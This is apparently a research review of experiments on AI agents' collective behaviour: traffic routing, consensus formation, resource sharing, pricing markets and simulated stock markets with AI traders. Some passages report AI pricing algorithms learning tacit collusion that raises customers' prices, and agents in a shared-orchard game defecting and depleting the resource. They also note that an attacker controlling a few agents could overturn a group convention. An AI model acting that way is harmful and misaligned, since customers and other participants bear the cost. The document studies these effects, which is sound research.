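The limit is one half only because the game has two equal roads. In the earlier example, where the side road has room for 40 of every 100 cars, people could offset agents that all took the side road only if agents made up no more than 40% of the cars. With four equal roads and every agent on the same one, the limit would be 25%. But agents that avoid one road out of four might spread over the other three, which would do much less harm. Ezaki and colleagues tested only two roads, with immediate feedback, so it is unclear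 whether agents in a real network would crowd onto one road or spread out.

### Who bears the cost

The group average also hides that agents were delayed more than people. With 10 agents, the average travel time was nearly the same as in a group of only people, but agents took about nine minutes longer than people. With 15 agents, they took 37 minutes longer, and people's travel times were 18 minutes shorter than in groups without agents. Across all the mixed groups, 129 of 240 people averaged less than 60 minutes, and no agent did.

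If these delays fell on the agents' owners, delegating would lose them time at high agent shares. In the ideal case with 15 agents, an owner who took over from an agent and chose the emptier road would travel for 44 minutes instead of 80. If enough owners did this, the agent share would fall back towards one half, so the problem might correct itself. But owners would need to notice that other people were travelling faster, and someone who sees only their own travel times may assume that traffic is bad everywhere. The delays in the experiment fell on seats in a game, so it doesn't show how real owners would respond.

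The way the researchers filled the groups weakens some of these comparisons. They first filled the groups that needed the most people, so groups with 5 agents tended to contain earlier arrivals. They also ran six of the 24 groups on later days, after seeing earlier results. In their planned test, imbalance grew with the agent share (p = 0.004), but that test assumes the eight sets of groups were independent. When they combined sets that shared recruitment periods, p rose to 0.06 or 0.25, the lowest values possible with so few units.

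Recruitment order matters little for the jump in travel time with 15 agents, because the limit makes a large imbalance unavoidable once the agents crowd one road. Each of the eight groups with 15 agents was more than twice as unbalanced as any group with fewer. Recruitment order is a bigger concern for how readily people adapt, since people recruited later might learn faster or slower.

### Warning only some of the agents

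In another experiment, every player was a GPT-5.4 mini agent but only some received the tip and warning. The others saw yesterday's travel times. In groups of 20, the average time followed a U-shaped curve:

| Agents warned | Mean travel time |
|---|---|
| 0 | 71 min |
| 5 | 65 min |
| 10 | 69 min |
| 15 | 80 min |
| 20 | 95 min |

Agents that saw travel times overreacted, and about 70% of them took the road that had been emptier. Only about 4% of the warned agents took it. If x is the share warned and neither type changes its behaviour in a mixed group, agents split evenly between the two roads when 0.695(1−x) + 0.038x = 0.5, so x is about 30%. In groups of 50, the average travel time was lowest, at 63.5 minutes, when 12 agents were warned.

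The calculation predicts the position of the minimum fairly well but overestimates its depth. With 12 of 50 agents warned, it gives an average of 60.2 minutes, over three minutes shorter than the actual result, partly because it ignores day-to-day variation. Still, all these agents ran on the same model, so giving agents different information can provide some of the benefit that using different models might. The best mixture also depends on how strongly each type reacts, so an operator who copied the 30% figure for another model could make traffic worse.

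### When a group needs to agree

Commuters do best when they split up, but many group tasks reward doing the same thing. Agents that resemble one another might help in those tasks. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*, tested this with groups of 24 that contained 0, 3, 8, 12 or 18 agents. In each of 40 rounds, players in random pairs each wrote a sentence describing the same abstract figure. They then saw their partner's sentence and earned more if the two were similar.

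Agreement is the average similarity between the players' final descriptions, and the last column of this table follows from the group sizes:

| Agent share | Agreement | Pairs made up of a person and an agent |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.70 | 0% |
| 12.5% | 0.75 | 23% |
| 33.3% | 0.53 | 46% |
| 50% | 0.59 | 52% |
| 75% | 0.73 | 39% |

A few agents slightly improved agreement, apparently by adapting to people's descriptions. When agents made up 33% or 50% of the group, neither side fully adapted to the other. At 75%, the group agreed again, but mostly on the agents' style of description. Groups led by people described the figure with words such as "rabbit" and "sit", while the group with 18 agents settled on words such as "triangle" and "square". Although agreement recovered, people were less happy with the final description when agents dominated.

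Agreement may have dipped at middle shares of agents partly because people and agents began with different descriptions, and mixed pairs are most common at those shares. This could happen even if the agents had no influence on how people wrote. But it can't explain why agreement was lower at 33% than at 50%.

Chen and colleagues ran only one group at each agent share, so no statistical test can separate the effect of the share from luck, such as a memorable description in an early round that could steer the whole group. The dip in agreement at a 33% share also depended on which model the agents used. With a smaller model from the same family, agreement at that share was 0.73 instead of 0.53, which is higher than among people alone.

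### Simple bots in human networks

An earlier experiment, *Locally noisy autonomous agents improve global human coordination in network experiments* (Shirado and Christakis, 2017), held the share of agents fixed and varied their behaviour. Each of 20 players in a network chose one of three colours, and the group succeeded if no two connected players had the same colour within five minutes. Players could see only their neighbours, and groups often got stuck when a conflict remained but no single player could improve matters by changing colour.

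In some groups, three simple programs, or bots, replaced three of the people, so agents made up 15% of the group. The bots chose whichever colour reduced conflicts with their neighbours, but some versions picked a random colour 10% or 30% of the time. The researchers also varied whether the bots had many or few neighbours.

Groups of people took a median of 232 seconds, compared with 103 seconds for groups with bots that had the most neighbours and acted randomly 10% of the time. Occasional random choices helped groups escape dead ends, even in parts of the network with no bots. Bots that never acted randomly reduced the number of conflicts but made the unsolvable ones last longer, while bots that acted randomly 30% of the time created too many new conflicts.

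Only one of the nine combinations of randomness and position was significantly better than having no bots, and each had just 20 groups. The benefit also appeared in a further experiment in which players knew about the bots, which makes chance a less likely explanation. Shirado and Christakis left the effect of the bots' share to future work. They later found, in *Network Engineering Using Autonomous Agents Increases Cooperation in Human Groups* (2020), that even one simple bot that intervened in people's connections could increase cooperation.

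### Markets with human and algorithmic sellers

Laboratory markets pose a different problem, because what benefits the participants can harm everyone else. Sellers earn more if they all keep prices high, but customers then pay more. When sellers do this without an explicit agreement, economists call it tacit collusion.

In *Algorithmic and Human Collusion*, Werner (2025) varied the number of algorithms in markets with two or three sellers. Sixty simulated customers bought from the cheapest seller and would pay at most 4. The competitive price was 1. The algorithms had learned a strategy by trial and error against other algorithms and did not keep learning when they faced people.

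In two-seller markets, prices were about the same with one algorithm as with two people, but higher with two algorithms. In three-seller markets, those with one algorithm were more competitive than those with only people. Prices could then rise as more sellers used algorithms, and could exceed those in all-human markets, especially when the people were inexperienced. This is another U-shaped risk for customers. However, there were only seven independent groups of three people and seven of two people and an algorithm, and outcomes in the mixed markets varied widely.

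A different algorithm had the opposite effect while making up the same share of sellers. *Human-Algorithm Interaction* (Normann and Sternberg, 2021) replaced one of three sellers with a program that starts with a high price and then copies its rivals in proportion, so if one of the two chose the high price in the last round, the program does so with a probability of 50%. By the third game, when participants did not know whether an algorithm was present, sellers chose the high price 51% of the time in markets with the algorithm and 22% in markets without it. When participants did know, the figures were 38% and 28%, which was not a statistically significant difference. A June 2021 draft of the paper also covered markets with four sellers, where one algorithm made no significant difference.

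The seller that used the algorithm earned less than its human rivals, just as the agents on the crowded road did worse than the people. The algorithm keeps offering high prices, which a rival can undercut to win all the customers. Each seller would therefore prefer that another seller adopted it, which could keep the share of such algorithms low even though all the sellers would benefit from having one in the market.

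People's beliefs about the presence of algorithms could also matter, regardless of how many are actually present. Farjam and Kirchkamp (2018), in *Bubbles in hybrid markets*, found that price bubbles in a laboratory asset market were smaller when people expected algorithmic traders to be present. Participants in the pricing experiment were worse than chance at telling whether they faced an algorithm. On average, they put the probability at 58% when there was none and 46% when there was one, perhaps because they took cooperation as a sign of a human.

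These market experiments all fixed the number of algorithms in advance. In *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?*, Normann, Rulié and colleagues (2025) let participants decide whether to hand pricing to a self-taught algorithm capable of collusion. In one version, participants delegated at the start of each game, and in another they received recommendations they could override. They delegated more when they could override the algorithm, and prices in both versions were lower than when people set prices without it. An algorithm that colludes with copies of itself may therefore fail to raise prices in a market where people choose when to use it.

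## Experiments on groups made up only of language models

Experiments on groups made up only of AI agents show what happens when the agent share reaches 100%. These groups have no people to take the empty road, as people did in the two-road game. The experiments are also cheap to run, so researchers can vary the number of agents or the mix of models and repeat each test many times. But they can't show how people would respond.

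### The naming game

Some habits are useful only because everyone shares them, such as driving on the left or calling an object by the same name. The naming game is a standard way to study how a group settles on such a convention without a leader. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, played it with groups of agents that all ran on the same language model. One turn goes as follows:

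1. A program picks two agents at random, usually from a group of 24.
2. Each agent chooses a name from a list without seeing the other's choice.
3. If the names match, both agents gain 100 points. If they differ, both lose 50.
4. The program adds the result to each agent's history, which covers its last five turns and appears in its next prompt.

The prompt describes a game with one partner and never mentions a group, but groups of agents still settled on a single name from a list of ten letters with each of the four models tested. This alone isn't surprising, because agents that copy their partner after a mismatch tend to spread whichever name is ahead.

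The choice of winning name is harder to explain. When the list contained only Q and M, agents with no history chose M 49–51% of the time, whichever model they ran on. Yet groups settled on M in all 40 runs with Llama 3, all 40 with Llama 3.1 and 36 of 40 with Llama 2, three models from Meta. Ashery and colleagues call this collective bias. Groups running Claude 3.5 Sonnet settled on M in 26 of 40 runs, which is weak evidence of such a bias because 40 flips of a fair coin would give a split at least that uneven about 8% of the time.

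The bias in Llama 3.1 appeared by an agent's third turn. An agent that had failed to match first with M and then with Q chose M 85% of the time, while an agent with the opposite history chose Q only 45% of the time. This put more Ms into other agents' histories, which strengthened the bias. The single model therefore already had the bias, but only in how it reacted to certain histories, so a test with an empty history did not reveal it.

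Critics have suggested that the models might be reproducing what they learned about the game in training. *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) argues that this objection overlooks the collective bias. Knowing the game might help agents agree, but it wouldn't give them a reason to prefer the name Q over M. Biased outcomes also appeared when the names were random strings of characters.

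### Overturning a convention

Ashery and colleagues then started groups with everyone already using the same letter and added committed agents, which always chose the other one. With too few of them, the group stayed mixed. With enough, everyone switched:

| Model | Group size | Committed agents needed to overturn M | Committed agents needed to overturn Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 48 | 6 (13%) | 1 (2%) |
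| Llama 3.1 70B | 24 | 10 (42%) | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24 | 5 (21%) | 5 (21%) |
| Llama 2 70B | 24 | 16 (67%) | 11 (46%) |

These critical shares are of committed agents among other AI agents, not of AI agents among people. An earlier experiment with people found a threshold of about 25%. The Llama 3.1 groups abandoned Q on their own, while the Llama 2 groups gave up M only when committed agents made up two-thirds of the group. An attacker trying to change a convention might therefore need to control one agent or most of them, depending on the model and the convention.

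The percentages are rough because one agent is 4% of a group of 24 and the Llama 3 result comes from three runs with a shorter memory, compared with ten runs for each other model.

### The effect of population size

In August 2026, Quadir, a communications officer at City St George's, University of London, announced that a follow-up study had appeared in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. An earlier version, *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2025), is by the same three researchers and a fourth, and covers Microsoft's Phi-4, OpenAI's GPT-4o, Alibaba's QwQ-32B and Meta's Llama 3.1 70B.

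Running a million copies of a language model would be too expensive. But with two words to choose from and a memory of five turns, an agent can have only 1,365 histories. The researchers recorded each model's probability of choosing each word after every history, then simulated agents that chose words with those probabilities. This let them test populations of two to a million agents.

The experiments used 11 pairs of words with social meaning, such as "man" and "woman". In groups of 24 agents, interaction sometimes strengthened a preference that single agents already had, sometimes reversed it, and sometimes created a preference where single agents had none. For "her" and "his", single agents of all four models had nearly the same preferences, but QwQ and Phi groups settled on "her" while GPT and Llama groups settled on "his".

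Larger populations were more predictable. Above a certain size, every simulation that reached agreement ended with the same word, though a few large Llama populations never agreed. The threshold was two agents for Llama choosing between "short" and "tall", but about 10,000 for QwQ choosing between "Black" and "White". Single Llama agents preferred "straight" to "gay", and populations reversed this preference only if they had at least six agents.

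A small bias shared by all agents is more likely to determine the majority in a larger group, because random differences between their choices average out. If each agent independently has a 51% chance of choosing one word, that word will have a majority about 54% of the time among 25 agents, 84% among 2,500 and 98% among 10,000. In the naming game, agents then react to one another, which can turn an early majority into full agreement.

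The number of agents and their share of the population are different variables. The share is 100% in all these simulations, whether there are two agents or a million. In practice, the two often rise together. If the share of a company's 10,000 employees who let agents negotiate for them grows from 1% to 50%, the number of agents also grows from 100 to 5,000, and a change in behaviour could come from either increase.

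Larger groups do not always find agreement easier. In *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia, 2024), each agent saw the opinions of the whole group instead of one partner's choice. *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (2026) gives the probability that an agent chooses one of two options as:

½ × [1 + tanh(βm)]

Here m is that option's lead, from −1 to 1, and β is the pull of the majority. When the lead is small, agents who update their opinions multiply it by about β, so β is similar to loop gain. A small lead grows if β is above 1 and fades if it is below 1. β falls as groups grow, and for Llama 3 70B it reached 1 at about 50 agents. More capable models could still agree in groups of about 1,000. The proposed explanation for the fall in β is that models struggle to perceive a small majority in a large group.

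Group size also affects the incentive to cooperate. Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, had three models write strategies as computer code for several games. In one game, each contribution doubles and the group shares it equally, so contributors get back 50% of what they put in when the group has 4 members but only 3% when it has 64. When simulated users copied others whose assistants earned more, larger groups drifted towards selfish strategies that left everyone worse off.

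### Competing for limited capacity

In *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, Johnson (2026) studied agents that compete for something only some of them can use at once, like cars looking for a charger. In each round, N agents each decide whether to try to use a resource with room for C. If no more than C try, those that tried gain a point each and those that held back lose one. If more than C try, the system overloads and the gains and losses are reversed.

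The main experiments had seven agents and used small, old models such as GPT-2. Each model read the recent numbers of attempts and forecast the next. From this forecast, a program calculated F, the probability that demand would fit within capacity. The agent then tried to use the resource with probability:

pF + (1 − p)(1 − F)

An agent with a p of 1 follows its forecast, and one with a p of 0 does the opposite. Johnson compared five levels of sophistication:

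| Level | Models | Agents adjust p over time | Agents form groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Identical | No | No |
| 2 | Identical | Yes | No |
| 3 | Different | No | No |
| 4 | Different | Yes | No |
| 5 | Different | Yes | Yes |

When there was room for fewer than about half of the agents, level 1 had the fewest overloads. When there was room for more than half, levels 4 and 5 did best and almost never overloaded. The crossover stayed near one half with 11 and 15 agents. Johnson attributes this pattern to how level 5 agents usually split into two opposing groups of three, plus a loner. A group of three overloads two chargers but fits easily on four.

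Coin tosses suggest a simpler explanation for much of this. Level 1 agents tried with a probability of C/N, so their demand was tuned to capacity. At level 5, demand averaged three or four even when there was room for more, which is about what seven fair coins would produce. The probability of overload with each kind of coin is easy to calculate:

| Room for | Coins tuned to capacity | Fair coins |
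|---|---|---|
| 1 of 7 | 26% | 94% |
| 2 of 7 | 32% | 77% |
| 3 of 7 | 35% | 50% |
| 4 of 7 | 36% | 23% |
| 5 of 7 | 36% | 6% |
| 6 of 7 | 34% | 1% |

The tuned coins do better below one half and worse above it, although neither kind of coin is intelligent. The crossover may therefore depend more on whether agents adjust their demand to capacity than on how sophisticated they are. Fewer overloads can also mean more waste, since one or two of five chargers sit idle when only three or four agents try to use them.

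Johnson also found that individual success and overload can peak together. When the system had room for only one agent, level 5 overloaded it in 91.5% of rounds, yet agents that tended to follow their forecasts won 84.2% of the time. Most of these wins came from holding back while others overloaded the system, which would usually leave a car, for example, still needing a charge. Only 8.5% of rounds had no overload, so at most about a tenth of the wins could have come from using the resource.

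Johnson's program supplied the rules for joining and leaving the groups at level 5, so it is unclear whether agents would form similar groups on their own. Johnson chose small models to represent devices that work without an internet connection, so the results may not apply to assistants running on much larger models.

*Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (Mori and Johnson, 2026) tested commercial models in a similar game. With four agents and room for two, larger models overloaded the system in 72.5% of rounds and smaller ones in 53.8%, compared with 31.25% if each agent had decided by coin toss. The runs also differed in other ways, such as the personalities assigned in the prompts, so model size may not explain the gap. With three agents and room for one, overload ranged from 25% when all the agents were cautious to 89% when all were optimistic. The optimistic agents' choices were almost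 uncorrelated, so a test of correlation alone would not have revealed the problem, as in the two-road game.

### Mixing stronger and weaker models

Chong, Khor and Ismady (2026), in *Crowded at the Frontier*, varied the mix of models in the minority game, where agents win by choosing the less popular side. Groups of 11 combined Gemini 3.1 Pro with the weaker Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Winners gained a point and losers lost one:

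| Stronger agents out of 11 | Stronger model's average lead over the weaker, per round | Variance of the group's choices, relative to coin tosses |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 1.00 |
| 1 | +0.11 | 0.89 |
| 2 | −0.02 | 0.96 |
| 3 | −0.04 | 0.97 |
| 6 | −0.33 | 1.60 |
| 11 | – | 2.59 |

The weaker agents chose almost at random, with only a slight lean towards one side after a given history. In the researchers' model, each stronger agent leans the other way about six times as strongly. The two groups' leans cancel out when about 14% of agents are stronger, and above that share the stronger agents' own choices create the majority they are trying to avoid. The stronger agents' measured lead disappeared at about 13%, close to the predicted share, but the prediction is imprecise, with a 95% range of 7% to 25%.

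Mixed groups fluctuated less than a group of only the stronger model, but hardly less than a group of only the weaker one. The benefit seems to come from having fewer agents that follow the same rule. Each mix had only one to three runs, so the small dip with one stronger agent could be due to chance.

### Sharing a river and an orchard

*OpenSocialJax* (Guo, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested current models in two games about shared resources. In one, apples grow only if agents spend time cleaning a river. In the other, agents pick apples in an orchard, and the apples grow back only if unpicked ones remain nearby. The study compared teams of five copies of the same model with a mixed team of Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and three open-source models (Qwen3.8-27B, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and GLM-5.3-Flash).

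In the river game, the mixed team collected more apples than any single-model team except Claude's. Its Claude agent did a growing share of the cleaning, while the DeepSeek and Qwen agents almost stopped cleaning, so the Claude agent earned far less than Claude agents did in the all-Claude team.

Mixing models did not help in the orchard. The mixed team stripped it as fast as teams of the other four models, and much sooner than the all-Claude teams. The Claude agent in the mixed team soon stopped leaving apples to regrow, noting that "Apples held back mostly go to others". Using only Claude, the most careful model, didn't save the orchard either. From the third of five trials, most agents in the all-Claude teams also decided that holding back wasn't worthwhile because others would take the apples, even though the others were copies of the same model.

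The incentives differ between the games because one cooperative agent can clean the river for everyone but can't stop four others from emptying the orchard. When Guo and colleagues told some agents to be selfish and others to help the group, a lone helper in the river game still earned more than agents in an entirely selfish team. In the orchard game, selfish agents earned more no matter how many others cooperated.

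Guo and colleagues tested only one mix, in three versions of each game, so they could not show how many cooperative agents an orchard needs. *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (2026) offers a hint from a game in which agents contribute to a common fund. Qwen agents contributed nothing when grouped together, but a group of four Claude agents and one Qwen agent maintained 99.5% cooperation for 20 rounds. Groups with two such defectors and nobody to enforce contributions did not sustain cooperation. With an elected manager, all six mixes of five models reached 99–100% cooperation, so the number of defectors a group can tolerate may depend on its rules as well as its models.

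## Simulated markets with a rising share of AI traders

Experiments with groups of language models usually fix the agent share at 100%. A simulated market can raise it from 0 to 100% in steps while everything else stays the same, which no real exchange would allow. But the researcher has to choose how orders move the price and who trades against the agents. The two most detailed studies disagree about where the danger lies, largely because these choices differ.

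### From orders to a price

*Dissecting AI Trading* (Ouyang and Sui, 2026) simulates markets of language models using a call auction, the closest copy of a real exchange. All traders submit their orders at once, each with a number of shares and a limit price. For each limit price, a program counts how many shares traders would buy and how many they would sell at that price. The smaller of the two counts is the number of shares that can trade, and the market price is the one at which this number is largest.

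Suppose that buyers want 3 shares at up to 16, 2 at up to 14 and 4 at up to 13, while sellers offer 2 shares at 12 or more, 3 at 14 or more and 4 at 16 or more:

| Price | Shares wanted | Shares offered | Shares that can trade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 9 | 2 | 2 |
| 13 | 9 | 2 | 2 |
| 14 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 16 | 3 | 9 | 3 |

The price is 14. If the buyers who will pay at most 13 all read the same good news and raise their limit to 16, then 7 shares can trade at 16 and the price jumps to that level.

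Many simulations skip the matching of orders and use a rule for how trades move the price. The rule in the market that Ross and colleagues built is:

New price = old price + δ × (shares bought − shares sold) / N

N is the number of traders, and δ is larger in a thin market, where orders move the price more. Because the rule divides by N, the price change depends on the average order. A hundred traders who each buy two shares move the price as far as ten thousand who do the same. This separates the effect of the agents' share from the effect of their number.

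### Replacing random traders with language models

Traders in the simulated market buy and sell one stock over 100 rounds. Its true value starts at 100, rises to 120 in round 33 and falls to 90 in round 66. Without AI agents, all the traders buy and sell at random. Ross and colleagues replaced increasing proportions of them with AI agents that saw the current price, its recent history, their own cash and shares, and a slightly inaccurate estimate of the true value. Every agent in a run used the same model, which was Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite.

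The pricing error is the average distance between the price and the true value. It fell steadily as the agent share rose, whichever model the agents used. The price rule explains why. If each agent buys λ shares for every unit by which the price is too low, and agents make up a share s of the traders, then each round closes a fraction δsλ of the gap. Doubling the share doubles the speed of the correction. A larger λ should help in the same way, and at a share of 100% it did:

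| Model | Shares bought per unit of underpricing (λ) | Pricing error |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite | 1.51 | 1.33 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.25 | 1.69 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.15 | 2.10 |

The same arithmetic implies a critical share of agents in a thin enough market. If δsλ is above 1, the agents overshoot the true value, and if it is above 2, the gap grows every round. The errors in the table suggest that the agents closed very roughly a third of the gap per round at full share, so this market was well below both thresholds.

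Random traders are a weak baseline for the agents. A price that never moved from 100 would be wrong by 10 on average, so anyone who can read the estimate and trade towards it will improve on that. In a real market, the people whom AI agents replace often have a view of what a share is worth. The result therefore shows that language models can use accurate information, but not that they use it better than the investors they would replace. Each condition also had only five runs.

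### When every agent reads the same false commentary

In a further experiment, Ross and colleagues added eight comments about the market to each agent's prompt in every round. In one version, the comments were generic and pointed in different directions. AI agents still made prices more accurate than random traders did, although volatility rose as the share of AI agents grew. Some of that rise is unavoidable, because a price that follows jumps in value has to move more than one that doesn't.

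In the other version, all eight comments said that the estimate of the true value was 25–30% too high and told the agents to trade on a lower figure. As the researchers raised the agent share in steps of 20 percentage points, the pricing error rose steeply. At 100%, it was five to seven times that of a market with only random traders.

The agents behaved much as they had before, but the true value had changed. When it rises from 100 to 120 while the price is still 100, an agent with accurate information buys, but an agent that takes 30% off the estimate arrives at 84 and sells. Each additional agent adds to the selling, just as each one added to the correction before.

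With mixed commentary, every order the agents placed moved the price towards the true value. With the false commentary, 68% of Gemini's orders did so, compared with 54% of Haiku's and 42% of Sonnet's. A figure near half can result from agents holding the price at a false level rather than guessing. Such agents buy about as often as they sell, and all their purchases count as correct because the price is below the true value.

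False belief alone may not explain the size of the error. A price that stayed 25–30% below the true value throughout would have been wrong by 26 to 31 on average, about three times the error of close to 10 for a price stuck at 100. If the random traders' error was also close to 10, the agents' error was five to seven times that, which means their selling pushed the price well below the level the comments supported.

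The experiment is close to a worst case. Every agent drew on the same false comments in all 100 rounds, nothing contradicted them, and no other trader knew the true value. If informed investors traded towards a true value of 100 as strongly as the agents trade towards 75, the price would settle between the two, at 95 if agents made up 20% of these traders and at 87.5 if they made up half. When the only other traders are random, the price moves towards 75 at any agent share, and a larger share mostly gets it there faster. The steep rise in error is therefore partly due to the market having no informed investors. Each condition also had only three runs.

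Other evidence makes it plausible that agents would follow such comments. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey of research on language models that trade, describes a study in which models copied analysts' ratings that appeared in their prompts. It also describes experiments at the Federal Reserve in which models herded less than people and relied mostly on their own information. The two findings are compatible, since an agent could ignore what other traders do and still accept whatever its prompt presents as information.

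### Adding AI wealth managers to real returns

The simulation by Saurabh Kohli starts from the daily returns of 20 large American companies from 1990 to 2022. It joins random blocks of these returns, about 20 days long on average, into new histories. Using blocks preserves the way turbulent days cluster. The new histories represent what would happen without AI agents. The agents' trades then push prices away from these histories by an amount that grows with the square root of their outstanding orders. The market absorbs 5% of those orders each day, so prices drift back.

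These agents are programs that follow rules, with opinions about as correlated as those of real language models. Each agent adjusts its client's portfolio to its latest opinions when the client opens the app, which happens more often after large market moves. It also checks the portfolio's risk every day. Half of the agents have a volatility target, which limits the client's holdings to:

Normal holdings × target volatility / measured volatility

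If measured volatility is twice the target, the agent sells half of the client's shares. All the agents measure volatility the same way from the same market, so many sell at the same time. Thirty percent of the agents also halve a client's holdings when the portfolio has fallen more than 15% from its peak.

Kohli's main measure is the tail loss, the agent-driven fall over five days. It rose from 62 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) at an agent share of 1% to 216 at 15%, without the share reaching a critical level. Across the scenarios, doubling the share raised the loss by about 39%, close to the 41% that a square-root relationship implies.

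Ordinary volatility hardly changed, rising from 19.5% a year without agents to 19.7% when they held 15% of the market. An annual rate of 19.5% corresponds to about 2.7% over five days, so even the agents' rare 2.16% falls are smaller than a normal five-day movement and easy to miss in the total. A supervisor who tracked only volatility would see almost no effect from a fifteenfold increase in the agent share.

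### Replaying past crises

Kohli then used the actual sequence of returns from seven periods of stress and added agents holding 10% of the market:

| Episode | Total fall without agents | Effect of agents on the total fall | Largest agent-driven fall on the way |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1998, Long-Term Capital Management | 25.3% | 2.5 points deeper | 5.6% |
| 2000–01, end of the dot-com boom | 26.3% | 1.1 points deeper | 3.5% |
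| 2008, financial crisis | 67.8% | 1.5 points shallower | 6.0% |
| 2011, euro crisis | 18.8% | 1.8 points deeper | 3.4% |
| 2018, volatility shocks | 23.2% | No clear change | 3.1% |
| 2020, start of the pandemic | 39.7% | 8.6 points deeper | 9.4% |
| 2022, falling market | 17.8% | No clear change | 2.1% |

The agents did the most damage in 2020, when prices fell fastest. In 2008 they also caused large falls, but the final low was no deeper. They had sold early, which brought some of the decline forward, and they bought again as volatility eased, before the market reached its low. In a long decline, this buying can support prices when they are weakest, but a crash that lasts a few weeks leaves no time for it to help.

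The share of AI traders mattered less than the type of crisis. Doubling the share from 5% to 10% increased the extra fall in the 2020 crisis from 6.1 points to 8.6, again roughly in proportion to the square root of the share. In the 2008 crisis, a 10% share made the fall slightly shallower.

The difference between fast and slow crises is more believable than any single number in the table. A replay holds everyone else's behaviour fixed, but a fall 8.6 points deeper in March 2020 might have led more investors to sell or central banks to act sooner. The historical returns already include the effects of the automated strategies of the time. Each estimate is an average of three runs.

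### Shared judgement or shared rules

The two studies seem to disagree about the source of the danger. Ross and colleagues attribute it to correlated judgement, which limits how far averaging can reduce the agents' errors. In Kohli's simulation, market-wide losses occur because many agents' risk rules make them sell at the same time, and making the agents' opinions more alike did not increase those losses. When agents with strong opinions held 5% of the market, the tail loss was 205 basis points if their opinions were fully independent and 144 if a single provider supplied all the opinions.

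Several modelling choices could produce this difference:

| Choice | Market with random traders | Market with wealth managers |
|---|---|---|
| Shares to trade | One | 20 |
| AI agents | Language models | Programs that follow rules |
| Automatic risk rules | None | Volatility targets and loss limits |
| Effect of an order on the price | Proportional to its size | Grows with the square root of its size |
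| Other participants | Random traders | Past returns, with prices that recover |
| What counts as harm | Average pricing error | Rare five-day falls caused by agents |

The number of different stocks probably matters most. If there is only one stock, a pessimistic agent has to sell it, and that stock is the whole market. With 20, most opinions are about which companies will do better, so an agent sells one stock to buy another. If a million agents agree, the favoured stock rises and the other falls, but the whole market may hardly move. By contrast, an agent following a risk rule sells some of every stock.

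Kohli's design also gives opinions little room to cause a market-wide fall, because they normally move a portfolio only slightly away from the client's standard allocation, whereas a risk rule can sell half of it. When Kohli tested this by making the opinions much stronger, large five-day moves in individual shares grew from 390 to 485 basis points, but the market-wide loss changed little, from 195 to 186. Strong shared opinions therefore caused crowding in particular companies, which would still hurt their shareholders.

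The studies also measure different kinds of harm. If a price stayed 25% too low for a year, it would raise the average pricing error every day, but Kohli's measure would register it only while the price was falling. Kohli's measure is better at capturing a brief crash. A 20-point crash that reversed after two rounds would add just 0.4 to an average error over 100 rounds.

The conflict mostly disappears when both studies look at the same event. Kohli made the agents' opinions too pessimistic for five days. When the error reached the agents of every provider, the market fell by about 1.2–1.3%, with one dominant provider or with ten equal ones. This is the counterpart of the false commentary, which every agent read. When the error affected only one provider, the fall depended on that provider's size:

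| Share of agents using the faulty provider | Largest fall |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.19% |
| 40% | 0.67% |
| 80% | 1.05% |

Provider concentration therefore matters when one provider fails alone. Using more providers doesn't protect against false information that reaches everyone, and in Kohli's simulation concentration has little effect on selling triggered by volatility. Ross and colleagues could not have detected that selling because their agents had no risk rules, and Kohli's agents can't misread a news story. A market in which real language models manage portfolios of many shares under risk rules would test both explanations. Trading records can't yet settle the question, because none of the studies covered by *AI Agent Observability in Finance* applies standard measures of herding to AI agents in live markets.

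### How many sellers it takes

Kohli's agents trade at most once a day. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) simulated a single hour of trading in one thinly traded stock, using decisions recorded from three language models. Each agent held 300 shares and made a decision every four minutes. When the same alarming headline reached nearly all the agents, most sold everything in one order. Crashes, in which the price fell at least 5% below the stock's true value, became abruptly more common as the number of agents grew. With agents based on DeepSeek V4 Flash, the price crashed in 2% of runs with 100 agents, 30% with 150 and 92% with 200. With 300 or more agents, it crashed in every run, whichever model the agents were based on.

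Two hundred agents held 60,000 shares in total. In the same market, an ordinary sale of 120,000 shares over ten minutes lowered the price by only 2.6%. The agents lowered the price more with half as many shares because they sold within about four minutes, before other investors could respond.

When that ordinary sale came without a headline, the number of agents needed for a crash depended on the model. With DeepSeek agents, which often sold after a fall once they were losing money, 32% of runs crashed with 200 agents and 94% with 300. With Gemini agents, which also bought after some falls, the crash rate reached 92% only with 800 agents. Agents based on GPT-5.6 Luna did not trade on price changes alone, so adding them never made the fall worse.

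These are counts of simultaneous sellers in a small market, and a heavily traded stock would need many more. We can't convert them into a critical share of AI traders without knowing how many other investors there are and how quickly they buy. But the counts show how a market with a square-root curve over days could still have an abrupt threshold within minutes.

### Speculators that plan ahead

The agents in all these simulations react to prices without trying to steer them. Winston Dou and Itay Goldstein of the Wharton School, with Yan Ji, studied AI speculators that can learn to steer prices. Their agents use reinforcement learning, or learning by trial and error. Goldstein (2026) explains in *AI Trading in Financial Markets* that each agent keeps a table of the profit it expects from every action in every situation, and adjusts an entry after seeing the result.

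In an earlier experiment, a few informed speculators used a basic learning algorithm that only reacts to past results. As a group, they would earn more by trading less aggressively on what they knew, and they often learned to do this without communicating. When the market had little random trading, they held back because they had learned that trading aggressively would lead the others to do the same. When it had a lot, they held back because unlucky results had taught them to avoid aggressive trading altogether. At levels in between, they competed. When they held back, prices contained less information and other investors found it harder to trade.

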